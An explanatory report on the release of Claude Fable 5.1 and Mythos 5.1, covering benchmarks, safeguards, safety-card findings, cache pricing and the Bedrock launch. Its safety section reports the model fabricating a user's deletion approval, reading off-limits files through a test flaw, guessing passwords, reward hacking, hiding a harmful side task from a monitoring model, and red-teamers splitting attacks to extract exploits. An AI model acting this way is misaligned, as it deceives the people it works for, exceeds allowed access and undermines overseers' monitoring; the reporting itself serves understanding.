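Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about five points more than Fable 5.1. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards are the obvious explanation for the gap, and Anthropic gives the same one. When a classifier flagged part of a test, Opus 4.8 completed the task if the flag was for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 did if it was for biology. Terminal-Bench includes computational biology, so a harmless task could easily have set off a classifier.

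The gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it may still be luck. The June models were about three points apart on the same test, with Fable 5 at 42 percent and Mythos 5 at 45. The gap did not shrink even though Anthropic loosened the safeguards, possibly because a stronger model loses more when an older one takes over. The true gap may also not have changed, since a two-point change is well within the margin of error.

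For a customer, the 55.8 percent is the more useful figure, because it includes the interruptions that a customer would get.

### What changed in the safeguards

Anthropic expects the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often per Claude Code session. Part of the drop comes from a change of policy rather than from more accurate classifiers. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had restricted on Fable 5. An Opus model still handles requests to write exploits (programs that make use of a flaw), to test a system by attacking it, or to look for flaws in compiled software, whose source code the user may not have.

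The classifiers now flag harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85 percent less often than they did when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic made this change to Fable 5 as well, so Fable 5 users benefit without switching models.

Outside testers tried to break the new cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions, its testers got useful material by splitting an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The process was slow and manual, and Anthropic thinks weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

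To make distillation harder, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation if they keep the record of Claude's reasoning. AWS warns that a program that does this on Bedrock gets a 400 error. Fable 5.1's text carries an invisible watermark, which Anthropic added to comply with European rules for models released after 2 August.

### Safety findings

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, as "low" instead of "very low". It had already raised the rating in an August report, after Claude models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, so the change does not reflect a finding about Fable 5.1 in particular.

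Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Experts who worked with the model found that it seldom had original ideas and was too optimistic about its plans.

Some results were better than those of earlier models. Models sometimes cheat in training, for example by finding the answers to a coding task instead of solving it. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Fable 5.1 was also harder to hijack with instructions hidden in a web page or file. On an outside benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time, down from 6.5 percent for Fable 5.

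The card also records several regressions:

- Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable answer to 5.3 percent of harmful requests, up from 3.1 percent for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own app, which has such instructions, the rate stayed at about 0.5 percent.
- It was more willing to state things it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false but considered it fairly harmless.
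- It was better at hiding. In one test, Anthropic told the model to do a harmful side task on a real computer system while another model watched. It succeeded unnoticed in about 22 percent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13 percent with it on, the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released.

The hiding test measures only ability, since the model was following instructions. But the result matters for anyone who relies on one AI model to monitor another, as Anthropic does.

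Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found more worrying behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation giving permission that the user had never written. An outside partner also caught the model using a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have reached. Fable 5 had earlier done the same thing unnoticed.

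Anthropic also found that some training tasks presented the model with a login screen but no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such tricks. Anthropic removed these environments from future training runs, but too late to affect Fable 5.1. In a separate test with a login screen and no password, every Claude model tried to guess the password every time. Companies that let Fable 5.1 operate their computers may want to limit what it could access by guessing a password.

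### What a long task costs

Fable 5.1 has the same basic price as Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Anthropic cut the price of cached input, text that the model has already processed and stored, by 75 percent, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

Cached input matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through many steps by itself. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program must resend the whole conversation at every step. With caching, the customer pays the full input price only for the new part.

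Suppose an agent makes 50 requests to repair a piece of software. Each request adds 4,000 tokens of new input, such as test results and the model's previous reply, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in response. The first request has no cached text, the second has 4,000 tokens of it, and the fiftieth has 196,000. Together that makes 4.9 million cached tokens:

4,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 4,000 × 1,225 = 4,900,000

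| Type of text | Tokens | Cost at the old cache price | Cost at the new cache price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | 4,900,000 | $4.90 | $1.23 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | | $9.40 | $5.73 |

The task becomes 39 percent cheaper. (The example charges new input at the ordinary price, although saving text to the cache has its own rate.)

The saving grows with the length of the task, because the total amount of cached text read rises roughly with the square of the number of requests. With 200 requests of the same size, the bill would fall 61 percent, from $97.60 to $37.90. That is more than Anthropic's estimate of up to about 45 percent for highly agentic work, based on four weeks of real use in August. Real agents often summarise long conversations, so they have less old text to reread.

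Anthropic estimates that the cut saves 25 percent on typical work. Since only the cache price changed, this implies that cached input made up about a third of a typical Fable 5 bill. Someone who asks single questions would save almost nothing. The cut applies only where customers pay by the token.

An agent that waits too long between steps also loses the savings from caching. AWS offers cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour on Bedrock. If the cache expired just before the fiftieth request in the example, the old text in that request would cost $1.96 instead of about 5 cents.

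### The launch on Bedrock

Bedrock customers could request the model as `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` from launch day, adding a `us.` or `global.` prefix on the bedrock-runtime endpoint. By November, AWS offered the `us.` version from four Regions in the United States and two in Canada. Customers in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America had only the `global.` version, which may send a request anywhere in the world. A German bank required to process its data inside the European Union therefore couldn't use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, even though AWS listed Frankfurt as a supported Region.

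The data rules had changed since June. Fable 5's `provider_data_share` setting, as its name suggests, let Amazon share data with Anthropic. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's launch post on a Hong Kong college's website, gives the terms of Fable 5.1's `aws_review` setting. Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, but the data stays within AWS and customers don't have to share it with Anthropic. Because the setting had changed, a company that updated only the model ID in its software could have got an error on launch day.

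For many companies, review by Amazon is easier to accept than sharing data with a second firm, but it still lets outsiders read confidential text. To address this, Anthropic developed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until then.

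The general rule on Bedrock did not change in the first ten weeks. On 11 November, AWS still told customers to select `aws_review` before using the model.

AWS also warned that Fable 5.1 refuses requests at a "materially higher" rate than previous Claude models. AWS was probably comparing it with the whole Claude range, which includes models with looser safeguards, so the warning may not contradict Anthropic's claim of fewer interventions. When Fable 5.1 refuses a request in most of Anthropic's own products, an Opus model takes over automatically, but a Bedrock customer's software has to recognise the refusal and send the request to another model. Some refusals come with a credit that makes the second attempt cheaper.

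### The clue and the product

The ID for Fable 5.1 is AWS's ID for Fable 5 with `-1` at the end. On 31 August, a reader could correctly identify the developer, the product line and the version number from the Bedrock error. The Fable name also pointed to a public release.

The ID gave no date and no information about the model's price, abilities or safeguards. Readers could have guessed that a Mythos 5.1 would come too, but only because Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June.

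Customers who saw only the model name on 31 August needed these missing details to decide whether to wait. A company about to start thousands of long agent tasks would have saved a good deal of money by waiting a day. A drug company whose research questions kept setting off the biology classifiers would have gained very little, since Fable 5.1 still sends such questions to an Opus model.

RuntimeWire described Fable 5.1 as a point release "after months of safeguard tuning". The part about safeguards agrees with Anthropic's statement that it had spent the past few months making them more precise. Fable 5 had been out for twelve weeks by then, so "months" is fair.

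But the phrase leaves out too much to be a good summary of the release. Anthropic could have adjusted the safeguards without a new model, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifiers. The phrase also omits the cheaper cache and the gains in scientific and office work, which probably mattered more to customers whose requests had rarely set off a classifier.

Whether "point release" understates the improvement depends on the test. Fable 5.1 more than doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, but gained only about one point on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with widely overlapping margins of error. On that broader measure, the change in version number from 5 to 5.1 seems about right.

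Anthropic released Fable 5.1 before OpenAI's Astra, although @synthwavedd had claimed on 20 August that Anthropic would wait. Axios quoted an investor who called releasing Fable 5.1 first "quite a flex".

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's strongest public model for just under ten weeks, until Fable 5.2 replaced it on 9 November. AWS will not retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, so customers with software built around it don't have to switch soon.
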